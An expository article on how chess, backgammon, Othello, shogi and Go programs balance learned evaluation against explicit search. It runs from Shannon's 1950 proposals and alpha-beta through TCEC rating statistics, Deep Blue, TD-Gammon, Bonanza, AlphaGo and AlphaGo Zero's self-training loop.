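# Learned intuition and explicit search: what engine tournaments show about how capable systems plan

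## How a program chooses a move, and what engine tournaments measure

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. Programmers have matched engines against each other in public since August 1970, when six programs and their developers gathered in New York. *2024 world computer chess championships* (2024), the organisers' notice for the last of the official world championships, describes the contests as the longest-running experiment in computer science. In 1974 the best programs played at about 1600 on the chess rating scale, roughly club level. The best are now rated near 3600, far above any human.

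An engine can play well by judging a position accurately without looking ahead, or by working through many of the positions that might follow. The balance between the two has shifted several times in fifty years, and match results show when. The results also bear on whether capable AI systems outside games will plan in explicit steps or rely on the judgement their networks learned in training.

### The game tree

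Take a position in which the program has two legal moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. That makes a small tree with four end points, or leaves. Give each leaf a score from the program's side, higher being better:

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +3 |
| A | A2 | +5 |
| B | B1 | +1 |
| B | B2 | +9 |

Move B can lead to the highest score in the tree, 9, but the opponent chooses the reply and will choose B1, which scores 1. Minimax accounts for this by taking the lowest score wherever the opponent is to move and the highest wherever the program is. A is worth min(3, 5) = 3 and B is worth min(1, 9) = 1, so the program plays A. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) proposed minimax for chess and sketched two designs based on it, a "Type A" program that examines every continuation and a "Type B" program that follows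 only selected ones.

Alpha-beta search gets the minimax answer with less work. If the program examines A first, it finds that A is worth +3. It then turns to B and finds +1 at B1. The opponent can now hold B to +1 or less whatever B2 contains, so the program skips B2. Missing the +9 there doesn't change its choice of move. The saving depends on the order of search. A program that starts with B finds that B is worth +1, then finds +3 at A1, but still has to check that A2 is not lower, so it visits all four leaves.

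Alpha-beta's advantage over plain minimax grows quickly with depth. With *b* moves in each position and a depth of *d* half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), plain minimax visits *b^d* leaves. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed that alpha-beta visits at least *b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1* leaves, a minimum it reaches when it always tries the best move first. For the toy tree, that is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 leaves. Chess positions have about 35 moves on average, so at a depth of six half-moves plain minimax visits about 1.8 billion leaves and perfectly ordered alpha-beta about 86,000. No engine orders its moves perfectly, but the gap explains why a good guess about which move to try first helps so much, even in a program that relies on depth.

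Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows its tree unevenly. It starts with only the current position and repeats one cycle, often many thousands of times. The program moves down the tree, choosing each move by a formula that favours moves that have done well and moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position and estimates which side is better there. Early programs made this estimate by playing the game out with random moves, which is why the method is called "Monte Carlo"; later ones run a neural network. The program then goes back up the path, updating each move's average score and visit count. In the toy tree, the first visits would fall on both A and B. As visits below B concentrated on the reply B1, B's average would sink towards +1 and most further visits would go to A. When time runs out, the program typically plays the move with the most visits.

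### Judgement at the leaves

In a real engine, the leaf scores come from an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking further ahead. People can write one by hand, with a set number of points for a knight, another for a rook, and a deduction for weak pawns. A program can also learn one from games. Programs that do this often use two networks, or one network with two outputs. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, and the search uses these probabilities to choose which moves to examine first. A value network estimates the result of the game from the position. The engine's learned intuition is what the two networks produce in one pass, before any search.

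If the evaluation were perfect, search would have nothing to add. Hsu (2022), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, a set of lecture slides, defines the perfect function as 1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one. Two players who had it would sit down, look at the board, and either agree a draw or see one of them resign. A program with that function would only need to try each legal move once and pick one that kept the best available result. (The position would have to include the move count for the fifty-move rule, or the program might shuffle its pieces in a won position for ever.)

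Complete search would also make evaluation unnecessary, because every line would end in a checkmate or a draw, which the rules of chess already score. But chess has too many possible games to search completely. Wagner, in a student report on the chess work of Shannon and Alan Turing, gives the usual estimate of about 10^120. Near the end of a game, there are few enough possibilities that people have completed the search, and endgame tablebases store the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. In one recent 100-game match between top engines, 34% of the games stopped because a tablebase already held the result, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025).

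Everywhere else, an engine's evaluation is imperfect and its search stops early, but a better evaluation can make up for less search, and more search for a worse evaluation. Programs differ in whether their evaluation is handwritten or learned, and in whether they examine few or many future positions while playing, and all four combinations exist.

| | Few or no future positions examined | Very many examined |
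|---|---|---|
| **People wrote the judgement** | Turochamp (1948), which Turing and David Champernowne designed on paper | Deep Blue (1997), the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov |
| **Training produced the judgement** | Google DeepMind's searchless chess transformer (2024) | Stockfish (since 2020) |

Turing had to work through Turochamp's moves by hand, so the program looked only about one move ahead, except when following captures, where it looked further. The DeepMind network does not build a search tree. Stockfish, the strongest engine of recent years, combines alpha-beta search with a small neural network, called an NNUE, that evaluates positions fast enough to be used on ordinary processors at every step of a deep search.

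People often treat the two questions as one. Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025) still sorts the field into "NN engines" and "traditional CPU engines", though the leading CPU engine had by then used a neural network for five years. Its main rival, Leela Chess Zero (Leela), also combines learned judgement with explicit search. Leela's network is much larger, its search is a form of MCTS, and it examines far fewer positions. A match between the two engines therefore compares two mixtures of learned judgement and search rather than intuition with calculation.

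### Where engines compete

The World Computer Chess Championship ran from 1974, when the Soviet program Kaissa won in Stockholm, to 2024. Its organiser, the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), let teams bring any machine they could get, so a title reflected both the program and its hardware. ICGA's *World Computer Chess Championship* shows that in 2023 Arasan ran on 24 processor cores and Jonny on a cluster of 3,200.

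The number of games was also small. In the final edition, nine programs played eight games each, and the ICGA's published results show Stoofvlees, Jonny and Raptor sharing the title with three wins and five draws each. Most of the wins came against the bottom two programs. The other seven drew 18 of their 21 games against each other, so the results give almost no basis for ranking them.

A parallel software championship ran every program on the same computer, but this has its own bias, because it favours programs whose way of judging positions suits that hardware. The 2024 machine had an ordinary Intel processor and no graphics card. *Sin Dolor No Hay Gloria* (Pascutto, 2025) describes Stoofvlees as a combination of MCTS, a deep convolutional network and a classical evaluation. Such a large network runs slowly without a graphics processor, so Stoofvlees's author, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, entered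 his older program Deep Sjeng instead, as he explained in the forum thread *ICGA WCCC and WCSC in Santiago de Compostela* (2024).

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), held online since 2010, has become the main engine tournament. Engines play through a series of leagues, and the top two of the season meet in a 100-game superfinal. In season 21, each engine had 120 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move, according to Lichess' *TCEC Season 21 Superfinal*. The median game of the season 27 superfinal, played with similar time limits, lasted 4 hours 25 minutes.

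All entrants share the organisers' hardware, but they use different parts of it. Chessdom reports that since 2025, engines like Stockfish have run on two server processors with a total of 512 threads, and engines like Leela on eight Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards. There is no neutral way to equate the two. The upgrade multiplied the number of graphics cores by more than twelve and the estimated processor benchmark by about five, so on paper it favoured Leela. Leela lost the last superfinal before the upgrade by 17 games (35 losses, 18 wins) and the first one after it by 15. These results give no sign that hardware was holding Leela back, but they are weak evidence, because both engines changed between the two matches and core counts are a crude measure of speed.

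TCEC starts its engines from selected opening positions instead of the normal starting position, for two reasons given in its openings FAQ. Engines that choose their own openings repeat each other, and in a 100-game trial between leading programs, 88% of the games fell into five opening classes. Neutral openings also push the draw rate towards 90% between closely matched engines at long time controls. So for each superfinal Jeroen Noomen, an opening specialist, picks 50 positions that mostly favour one side, some by more than the value of a pawn. The engines play each position twice with colours swapped, and the two games count together as a game pair. The FAQ gives a target of 65 to 80% draws, but recent superfinals have had far fewer, with 47% in season 27 and 43% in season 28. The selected openings also test engines' judgement of unfamiliar positions, since networks, in TCEC's view, train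 mostly on lines they favour and neglect the rest.

Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship runs around the clock at faster speeds. Its rapid games give each side 10 minutes plus 3 seconds a move. Engines have less time to think but play more games. AndrewGrantEthereal's *CCC25 Blitz* describes a series of stages that starts with an entry league of 168 games and ends with a 500-game final.

Rating lists pool games from many testers and don't name a champion. The oldest, the SSDF list, goes back to the dedicated chess computers of the 1980s. CCRL, founded in 2005, uses a time control equivalent to 40 moves in 15 minutes on a specific Intel processor. Volunteers run a benchmark on their own machines and adjust the time to match. They use general opening books of at most 12 moves a side, switch off any learning between games, and usually play about 30 games per pair of engines.

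### From scores to ratings

All these events turn results into Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player stands *d* points above another, its expected score per game, with a draw counting one half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. To convert a match score *E* into a rating lead *d*, the formula can be rearranged as *d* = 400 × log₁₀(*E* / (1 − *E*)).

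Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that Stockfish scored 57.5 out of 100 against Leela in season 28. The ratio 0.575 / 0.425 is 1.353, and multiplying its base-10 logarithm, 0.131, by 400 gives a lead of about 53 rating points. The ratings Chessdom published before the season, 3728 for Stockfish and 3693 for Leela, implied a score of 55. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the next superfinal, early in 2026, 59–41 against a newcomer called Reckless. The same calculation gives a lead of 63 rating points for that match.

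A 100-game match gives only a rough estimate of a rating lead. For season 26, which Stockfish won 57–43, the Leela Chess Zero project lists a lead of 49 points with an error of 49. For season 28, the same kind of calculation, treating the games as independent, gives a lead between about 2 and 106 points. A 500-game match cuts the margin of error by more than half. *CCC24 Rapid*, by AndrewGrantEthereal, reports that Stockfish scored 300 out of 500 in a blitz final against Torch, Chess.com's own engine. That gives a lead of 70 points, which is a more reliable estimate than the other two, though the games were played much faster.

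Games from chosen openings are not independent, however. If a position favours White so heavily that White wins both games, the pair ends 1–1 and shows no difference between the engines, yet a count of single games records two decisive results. Counting by pairs usually gives a smaller margin of error and sometimes leads to a different conclusion. Leela won 21 games in the season 28 superfinal, but *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) records that it won none of the first ten pairs while Stockfish won five, so whenever Leela won a game in that stretch, Stockfish won the game with colours reversed. Leela also lost game 43 on time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug, and a rating counts that loss like any other.

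The size of an engine's rating lead also depends on the openings. Suppose two engines play 100 games from balanced positions, and one wins 7, loses 3 and draws 90. It scores 52 out of 100, which gives it a lead of 14 rating points, but the same engine might lead by 50 from sharper positions. *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (Banks, 2024) makes this point about CCRL, the rating list Banks helps to run. CCRL uses balanced openings, so the top engines mostly draw and their ratings bunch together. Absolute ratings can't be compared between lists, because adding 1,000 points to every engine on a list would leave all its predictions unchanged. Even within one list, the formula assumes that a single number can describe each engine's strength, which fails when engine A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

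## 1950 to 1997: deep search wins at chess, learned judgement at backgammon and Othello

Shannon expected his Type A program, which examines every continuation, to be slow and to play badly. With about 30 legal moves in a position, looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions. Even at a millionth of a second each, which he thought very optimistic, a single move would take more than 16 minutes. Its play would be weak because it would always stop at exactly three moves, even in the middle of an exchange. If White had just captured a queen and Black was about to recapture, it would count White as a queen ahead.

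Human masters examine far fewer positions. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud over a position, and in the example Shannon reproduced, the player examined 16 lines and 44 positions. Shannon's Type B program would get closer to this with two handwritten rules. The first would keep a line going until no piece was in immediate danger. The second would score each move for promise, with high marks for checks, captures and attacks, and drop the moves that scored low. Shannon saw that the second rule could discard good moves, since a move that leaves a piece to be taken looks bad at first sight but is often very strong.

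Shannon thought a chess program should calculate much more than a person does, with a little selection of which moves to examine, rather than copy human thinking. Computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns. He also considered a program that would adjust its own evaluation weights from the results of its games, but the methods he could think of seemed impractical.

### Full-width search takes over

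The first programs gave some support to selection. UC Irvine's lecture notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe a Type A program at Los Alamos that took 12 minutes to search four plies (a ply is one half-move) on a reduced six-by-six board, and beat weak players. A Type B program on an IBM 704 searched four plies of full chess in eight minutes and played like a passable amateur. The IBM machine was about four times as fast, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

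Shannon had made his estimate without alpha-beta search, which at best would have cut his 16 minutes to a fraction of a second. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* puts the turning point in the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made Type A programs the stronger kind. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University had won the first American computer championships with a selective program. In 1973 they replaced it with Chess 4.0, which searched every move to a set depth and then followed captures. Chess 4.0 saved the time the old program had spent choosing which moves to search, and it could no longer discard the best one by mistake. Chess 4.6 won the world championship in 1977.

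Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs, went further in the same direction. It used special circuits to generate and score moves, and examined about 160,000 positions a second. ICGA's *Belle* records it scoring 2.5 out of 4 at the 1977 championship and 3.5 out of 4 in 1980, when it tied for first place with Chaos, one of the few selective programs left. Belle won the playoff convincingly, which Tony Marsland's survey *Computer Chess and Search* calls perhaps the best evidence until then that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. A playoff is a tiny sample, but the next champion is further evidence. Cray Blitz started out as a selective program, but its programmers had abandoned selective search by the time it won in 1983 on a Cray supercomputer.

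### What an extra ply is worth

Thompson measured the value of search depth by having Belle play copies of itself that differed only in how many plies they searched. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes two of these experiments. In the first, versions searching three to eight plies each played 20 games against the version one ply deeper, and an extra ply was worth 246 rating points on average. In the second, six versions searching four to nine plies all played each other, in 300 games total, and the average was 217 points per ply.

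Those figures fit Monty Newborn's rule of thumb that doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points. With alpha-beta, each extra ply multiplied the work by about 5.5, which is roughly two and a half doublings, so a ply should be worth about 250 points. In the second experiment, from about six plies on, Belle's rating grew more slowly than that. Thompson later recalled that the curve was flattening, but he couldn't tell where it would level off. He estimated that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

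The matches were too short to show how fast the gain was shrinking. In the first experiment, for instance, the five-ply version beat the four-ply version 14.5 to 5.5, a lead of 168 points. But with only 20 games, the 95% interval runs from about 20 points to more than 400.

Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon used the same method in 1990 to find out whether a program's chess knowledge affects how much it gains from deeper search. They tested their machine Hitech against Lotech, the same machine with much of its chess knowledge removed. An extra ply was worth 195 points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech. Lotech's larger gain is what one would expect if search can make up for missing knowledge. But each pairing had only 16 games, and Heinz judged the results, like Thompson's, not statistically significant.

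By the mid-1990s, chess looked like an exception. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) noted that in Othello and checkers each extra ply helped less than the one before, while a chess program searching one ply deeper kept scoring about 80%. A companion paper, *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997), argued that the steady gain in chess was misleading. It proposed a single trade-off between search and knowledge for all three games, and attributed the chess results to peculiarities of chess and of chess programs, which made many mistakes and played very long games against themselves. A long game full of errors gives the deeper searcher many chances to profit, so it can go on winning even when the extra ply improves fewer of its moves.

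Heinz didn't find their evidence convincing and calculated that it would take at least 1,000 games per match to settle the question. He ran them with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program:

| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
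| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

Heinz could say with 95% confidence that returns diminish. As depth increased, the deeper version drew games it would have won at lower depths, but it didn't lose more often. The numbers don't apply directly to Belle, because Fritz's "12 plies" was a nominal depth: it cut some branches short and extended others. Still, even the twelfth ply was worth 84 points, which explains why programmers kept trying to make their programs faster.

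A contribution to the *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a discussion at the main international AI conference, complained that because faster chess programs played better, people were rewarded for making a move generator 10% faster and drawn away from long-term work such as chess programs that learn. The checkers program Chinook had deep search and endgame databases, but in 1992 it lost a title match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, by two wins to four. Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993), in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, concluded that the brute-force techniques of the day would not be enough to beat human champions at games as complex as checkers.

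### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, 3.5–2.5. It had 480 chess chips, each of which could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report an average of 126 million positions a second over the match's longer searches. In three minutes Deep Blue examined every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies, close to what Thompson had guessed a title contender would need. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two positions a second.

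Deep Blue was fast, but it also searched selectively. An earlier machine, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead in the lines that mattered. Having learned from that game, Deep Blue's designers gave up about two plies of full-width depth to follow forcing lines further. When a move was much better than every alternative, the search gave that side credit, and it extended the line once the credit passed a threshold. In one test position, a smaller version of the machine reached an estimated 30 to 40 plies in its longest lines. This approach was safer than Shannon's form of selection because every move still got a minimum search.

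People designed almost all of the evaluation function. It added up the values of about 8,000 features, from a piece on a given square to complicated patterns of pawns around a king. One rule gave a rook about half the value of an open file if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn, and Campbell and colleagues say this rule was critical in game 2. After Kasparov beat the previous version 4–2 in 1996, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the following year on the evaluation. Hsu (1999) says in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that they also altered feature weights between games of the 1997 match.

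A small part of the evaluation was learned. The team used a training method developed by their IBM colleague Gerald Tesauro to check the weights for pawns sheltering the king. The hand-set values were systematically too low, so the team raised them before the match.

Six games are too few to establish which player was stronger, and the number of positions searched is a poor guide to strength. Campbell and colleagues estimated that Deep Blue's 480 chips did only 8% to 12% of the useful work that perfect coordination would have allowed, and thought that more pruning might have improved the search considerably. A few years later, Vladimir Kramnik was preparing for a match against a version of Fritz. He went through the 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop and was shocked to find that Fritz played better than Deep Blue.

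### TD-Gammon

Tesauro had already written TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that took nearly the opposite approach. It used a small neural network and, in its original form, looked only one ply ahead. After each roll of the dice, it tried every legal play, scored the resulting positions with the network, and chose the play that scored best.

It learned by playing against itself, using a method called temporal-difference learning. Suppose the network gives a player a 60% chance of winning, and after the next turn it says 50%. The second estimate has seen more of the game, so it is probably nearer the truth, and the program adjusts the network to make the first estimate lower. If *Y_t* is the estimate at turn *t*, the change in the network's weights *w* is

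Δw = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w Y_k.

The term in brackets is the difference between successive estimates, and α sets the size of the step. Each gradient ∇_w *Y_k* gives the direction in which to move the weights to raise the estimate at turn *k*. λ, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches earlier turns. At the end of a game, the actual result replaces *Y_{t+1}*, so the estimates are ultimately corrected using real wins and losses.

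A version of TD-Gammon that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as the best earlier backgammon programs. Stronger versions also received features that Tesauro designed by hand. A version that trained on 1.5 million games of self-play and searched two plies lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

Search helps in backgammon too, since later versions searched three plies and played significantly better for it. Human experts can't look far ahead because of the dice, so matching them showed only that a program's judgement was good enough to beat other shallow searchers.

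### Logistello

Michael Buro's Othello program Logistello combined learned judgement with deep search. In August 1997, three months after Deep Blue's match, it beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. If two players were equally strong, a given side would win all six games in only about one match in 64, so this short match is stronger evidence of which side was better than Deep Blue's match is.

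Buro chose groups of squares, such as the eight along an edge. Each square is empty, black or white, so an edge has 3^8 = 6,561 possible configurations. Each configuration had its own weight, which changed with the stage of the game. To score a position, the program looked up the weight for each group's current configuration and added the weights together. There were more than a million weights, too many to set by hand, so Buro fitted them by regression to positions whose results he knew.

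Buro also used data to decide what to search. Logistello first ran a shallow search of a branch and used it to predict what a deep search would find. If the prediction fell far enough outside the range that could affect the choice of move, the program skipped the deep search. Shannon's Type B program needed a handwritten rule for discarding moves. Buro measured how often such a rule would be wrong and set the cut-off accordingly.

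### Why the games differed

How deeply a program can search depends on how many continuations each turn adds. Backgammon has 21 distinct rolls and about 20 ways to play each, so every extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 420. Alpha-beta can skip few of these because the program has to average over the dice. Othello has about 10 moves in a typical position, far fewer than chess. The table shows how deeply a program could search each game by examining 100 million positions, assuming perfectly ordered alpha-beta in Othello and chess and no pruning in backgammon.

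| Game | Depth from 100 million positions | Leading program in 1997 | Source of its judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | About 3 plies | TD-Gammon | A network trained by self-play, with some handmade inputs |
| Chess | About 10 plies | Deep Blue | Mostly handwritten features and weights |
| Othello | About 15 plies | Logistello | Handmade patterns, with weights fitted to game data |

One move can also change the evaluation more sharply in chess than in backgammon. A chess position can look excellent even though the opponent can take a queen on the next move, and a program that doesn't examine that capture will misjudge the position. The value of a backgammon position changes more smoothly because it averages over many possible dice rolls. TD-Gammon also had to rank only about 20 similar positions at a time, so an error that affected all of them equally didn't change its choice of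 move.

The time needed to evaluate each position also mattered. A network like TD-Gammon's, with 198 inputs and 80 hidden units, needs about 16,000 multiplications per position. That hardly matters when ranking 20 plays, but it would have made a chess program of the time search several plies less deeply. Logistello's table look-ups were fast enough to use inside a deep search. In an ordinary program every added feature slowed the search, but Deep Blue's chips took the same time to score a position however many of their features were in use.

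These differences explain how deeply the programs searched better than they explain whether their judgement was learned or handwritten. Othello allows the deepest search of the three games, but its best program still learned its weights. Chess programmers had mostly worked on speed, and when the Deep Blue team did try learning, on the pawn shelter, the results corrected the experts. The results of 1997 therefore gave little reason to think that chess evaluation had to be handwritten, and twenty years later AlphaZero learned its own from self-play.

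## 2006 to 2018: learned judgement joins search in shogi, Go and chess

Learned evaluation overtook handwritten evaluation in shogi, or Japanese chess, about a decade before it did in chess. A shogi player who captures a piece can later drop it on the board as their own. This gives shogi more legal moves than chess and makes a lead in material less decisive. *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search* (Hoki and Kaneko, 2014) argues that a shogi program's strength therefore depends more on its evaluation than a chess program's does.

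### Bonanza

Kunihito Hoki was working in a university chemistry department when he wrote Bonanza. The program entered its first World Computer Shogi Championship in May 2006, in a field of 43 teams. Takizawa, in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(5A)*, records that it came through two qualifying rounds and won the final with six wins and one loss. It was lucky to beat one rival, Gekisashi, which had found a forced mate but played the wrong move because of a bug.

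Bonanza used a conventional search, which Chess Programming Wiki's *Bonanza* describes as alpha-beta with the usual ways of cutting unpromising lines short. Its evaluation was new because a training procedure set the weights of the features Hoki chose. In *Optimal control of minimax search results to learn positional evaluation*, Hoki reports fitting more than 10,000 weights to about 60,000 game records, and knew of no earlier learning method for chess-like games good enough for practical use.

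Logistello's weights had come from the results of positions. Hoki used the moves that experts chose, and looked for weights that would make a search choose the same ones. For each training position, the procedure ran a shallow search after every legal move to get a score *s* for that move. In the version that Hoki and Kaneko later published, the main quantity to minimise is

J = Σ_positions Σ_other moves 1 / (1 + e^{a(s_expert − s_other)}),

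where *a* sets how sharply the function responds to differences. A term is close to 0 when the expert's move scores well above the alternative, and close to 1 when it scores well below. J is therefore roughly a count of the moves that the program wrongly prefers. Each score comes from the evaluation of one position, the one at the end of the line that the search expects. The procedure changes the weights to raise that value for the expert's move and lower it for the others, then searches again, because new weights change the expected lines.

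One seven-game final is weak evidence for the method, but later results also supported it. GPS Shogi used a handwritten evaluation until 2008 and failed to reach the final for three years in a row. In 2009 it switched to a variant of Hoki's method and won the title. Its programmers may have improved other things too, but Hoki and Kaneko found no program with a conventional handwritten evaluation in the top five from 2009 to 2013. By then Bonanza had about forty million weights.

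Evaluations played better when they learned from stronger players. One that learned from the games of weak amateurs won 33% of its games against one that learned from grandmaster games, and one that learned from strong amateurs won about 42%. Learning helped less in chess. Hoki and Kaneko added 39,312 learned weights to Crafty, a well-tuned chess program, and it solved only slightly more test problems.

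### Go without an evaluation function

Bonanza's method needed features worth weighting, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, says that Go was so subtle that no scientist had found successful heuristics. A chess program can follow the captures to a quiet position and count the pieces. In Go, all stones are alike, and a group's value depends on whether it will survive, which may depend on fights elsewhere on the board. Go also has about 250 legal moves per position, compared with 35 in chess, so a program can't make up for poor evaluation by searching deeply.

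Any program can score a finished game, though, so the average result of random playouts can replace an evaluation function. Bernd Brügmann tried this in 1993, but nobody took it seriously, according to Coulom's *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*. A group of researchers in Paris revived the idea around 2000.

Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, introduced the first form of MCTS, which used playout results to choose where to grow the tree. A plain average of those results undervalues a strong move because it includes replies to the opponent that the program would never choose. Coulom's method started with averages and moved gradually towards minimax values as the number of playouts grew.

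His program Crazy Stone won the gold medal on the nine-by-nine board at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. It scored 17 out of 20 in that event but only 2 out of 10 on the full board, according to Game AI Forum's *Crazy Stone*. A year later another MCTS program, MoGo, won the full-board tournament. By then Crazy Stone had gained a library of local patterns, which it used to make its playouts more sensible and to remove bad moves from the tree.

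A later tournament gives some idea of how much MCTS added. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports a rating of 431 for GnuGo, which used the best search methods from before MCTS, and ratings between 1148 and 1929 for four MCTS programs. Part of the gap is due to hardware, since GnuGo ran on one processor and Crazy Stone, one of the MCTS programs, ran on 32.

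These programs still played unevenly. Huang and Müller's *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* lists positions with several simultaneous fights among their known weaknesses. Accumulated playout errors may explain this. If playouts misplay each fight a quarter of the time, they will misplay at least one of three separate fights 58% of the time, and the average result will be badly wrong.

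### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, put deep neural networks in charge of both the choice of moves and most of the evaluation. DeepMind trained it in three stages:

1. A policy network learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions played by strong amateurs online. It predicted 57% of them correctly, against 44% for the best earlier system.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from games it won more likely. It then beat the original in more than 80% of games. With no search at all, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, an MCTS program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.
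3. A value network learned to predict the winner of a position. At first it memorised games, because neighbouring positions are almost identical and share a result. DeepMind solved this by taking a single position from each of 30 million self-play games.

During a game, AlphaGo used MCTS guided by the policy network. It scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of a fast playout. The policy network came from the first stage of training, although the second-stage network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that the first-stage network suited search better because people consider a range of promising moves, while self-play had concentrated the second-stage network on a single best one.

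They also removed parts of the program and rated what was left, at five seconds a move on one machine:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Search with playouts and simple patterns, no deep networks | 1457 |
| Search with policy and value networks, no playouts | 2177 |
| Search with policy network and playouts, no value network | 2416 |
| Search with both networks and playouts | 2890 |

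The policy network alone and the search without deep networks were about equally strong, and both were far weaker than the combination. But a more accurate network didn't always make a better program. A larger policy network, averaged over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, won 69% of games against the standard one when both played without search. It also took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5, and inside AlphaGo's search, the version using it won only 5% of games.

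In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### How AlphaGo Zero chooses what to examine

AlphaGo Zero used no human games and no playouts. It had a single network with policy and value outputs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule that steers its search. At each position in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest

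Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability the network assigned to the move before any search. N is the number of visits to all moves in the position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c sets how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, so that √N is 10:

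| Move | P | n | Q | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 79 | 0.30 | 5/80 = 0.063 | 0.363 |
| B | 0.4 | 19 | 0.20 | 4/20 = 0.200 | 0.400 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | −0.10 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 0.233 |

The program follows B because it has examined B much less than A, even though A has the better average. It continues down the tree by the same rule until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. Say the value is −0.60 from the program's side. B's average drops to (19 × 0.20 − 0.60)/20 = 0.16, and its total drops to about 0.35. A's total is now higher, at 0.36, so the next simulation follows A.

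Unlike Shannon's proposed selective program, the rule never excludes a move outright, but it can rank a move so low that the search ends before trying it. If the network gave a fourth move a probability of 0.001, its bonus before any visit would be 0.001 × √N. With A's average still at 0.30, the search would need about 90,000 simulations before it tried that move once. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training. To keep such moves from going untested, DeepMind mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each training search.

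### Search as the network's teacher

After a search, each move's share of the visits can be used as a new probability for that move. In the example, the network gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first 100 visits were split 79, 19 and 2, so the new probabilities are 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02. These are usually better because the search has looked ahead, and the network can learn from the difference between the two sets.

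AlphaGo Zero's training repeated this cycle:

1. The program plays games against itself, searching before every move. It stores each position with the search's probabilities π and, once the game is over, the result *z*.
2. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities **p** move towards π and its value *v* towards *z*.
3. The new network guides the next round of searches. Because it starts with better guesses, the same number of simulations gives stronger play and better examples to learn from.

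Step 2 minimises

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the moves. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. As DeepMind (2017) put it, AlphaGo Zero became its own teacher. The rules of Go kept the process honest, because they decided who had won each finished game.

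Each new network had to win more than 55% of a 400-game match against the best one so far before it could generate training games. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, using 4 of Google's neural-network chips (TPUs) while the older version used 48.

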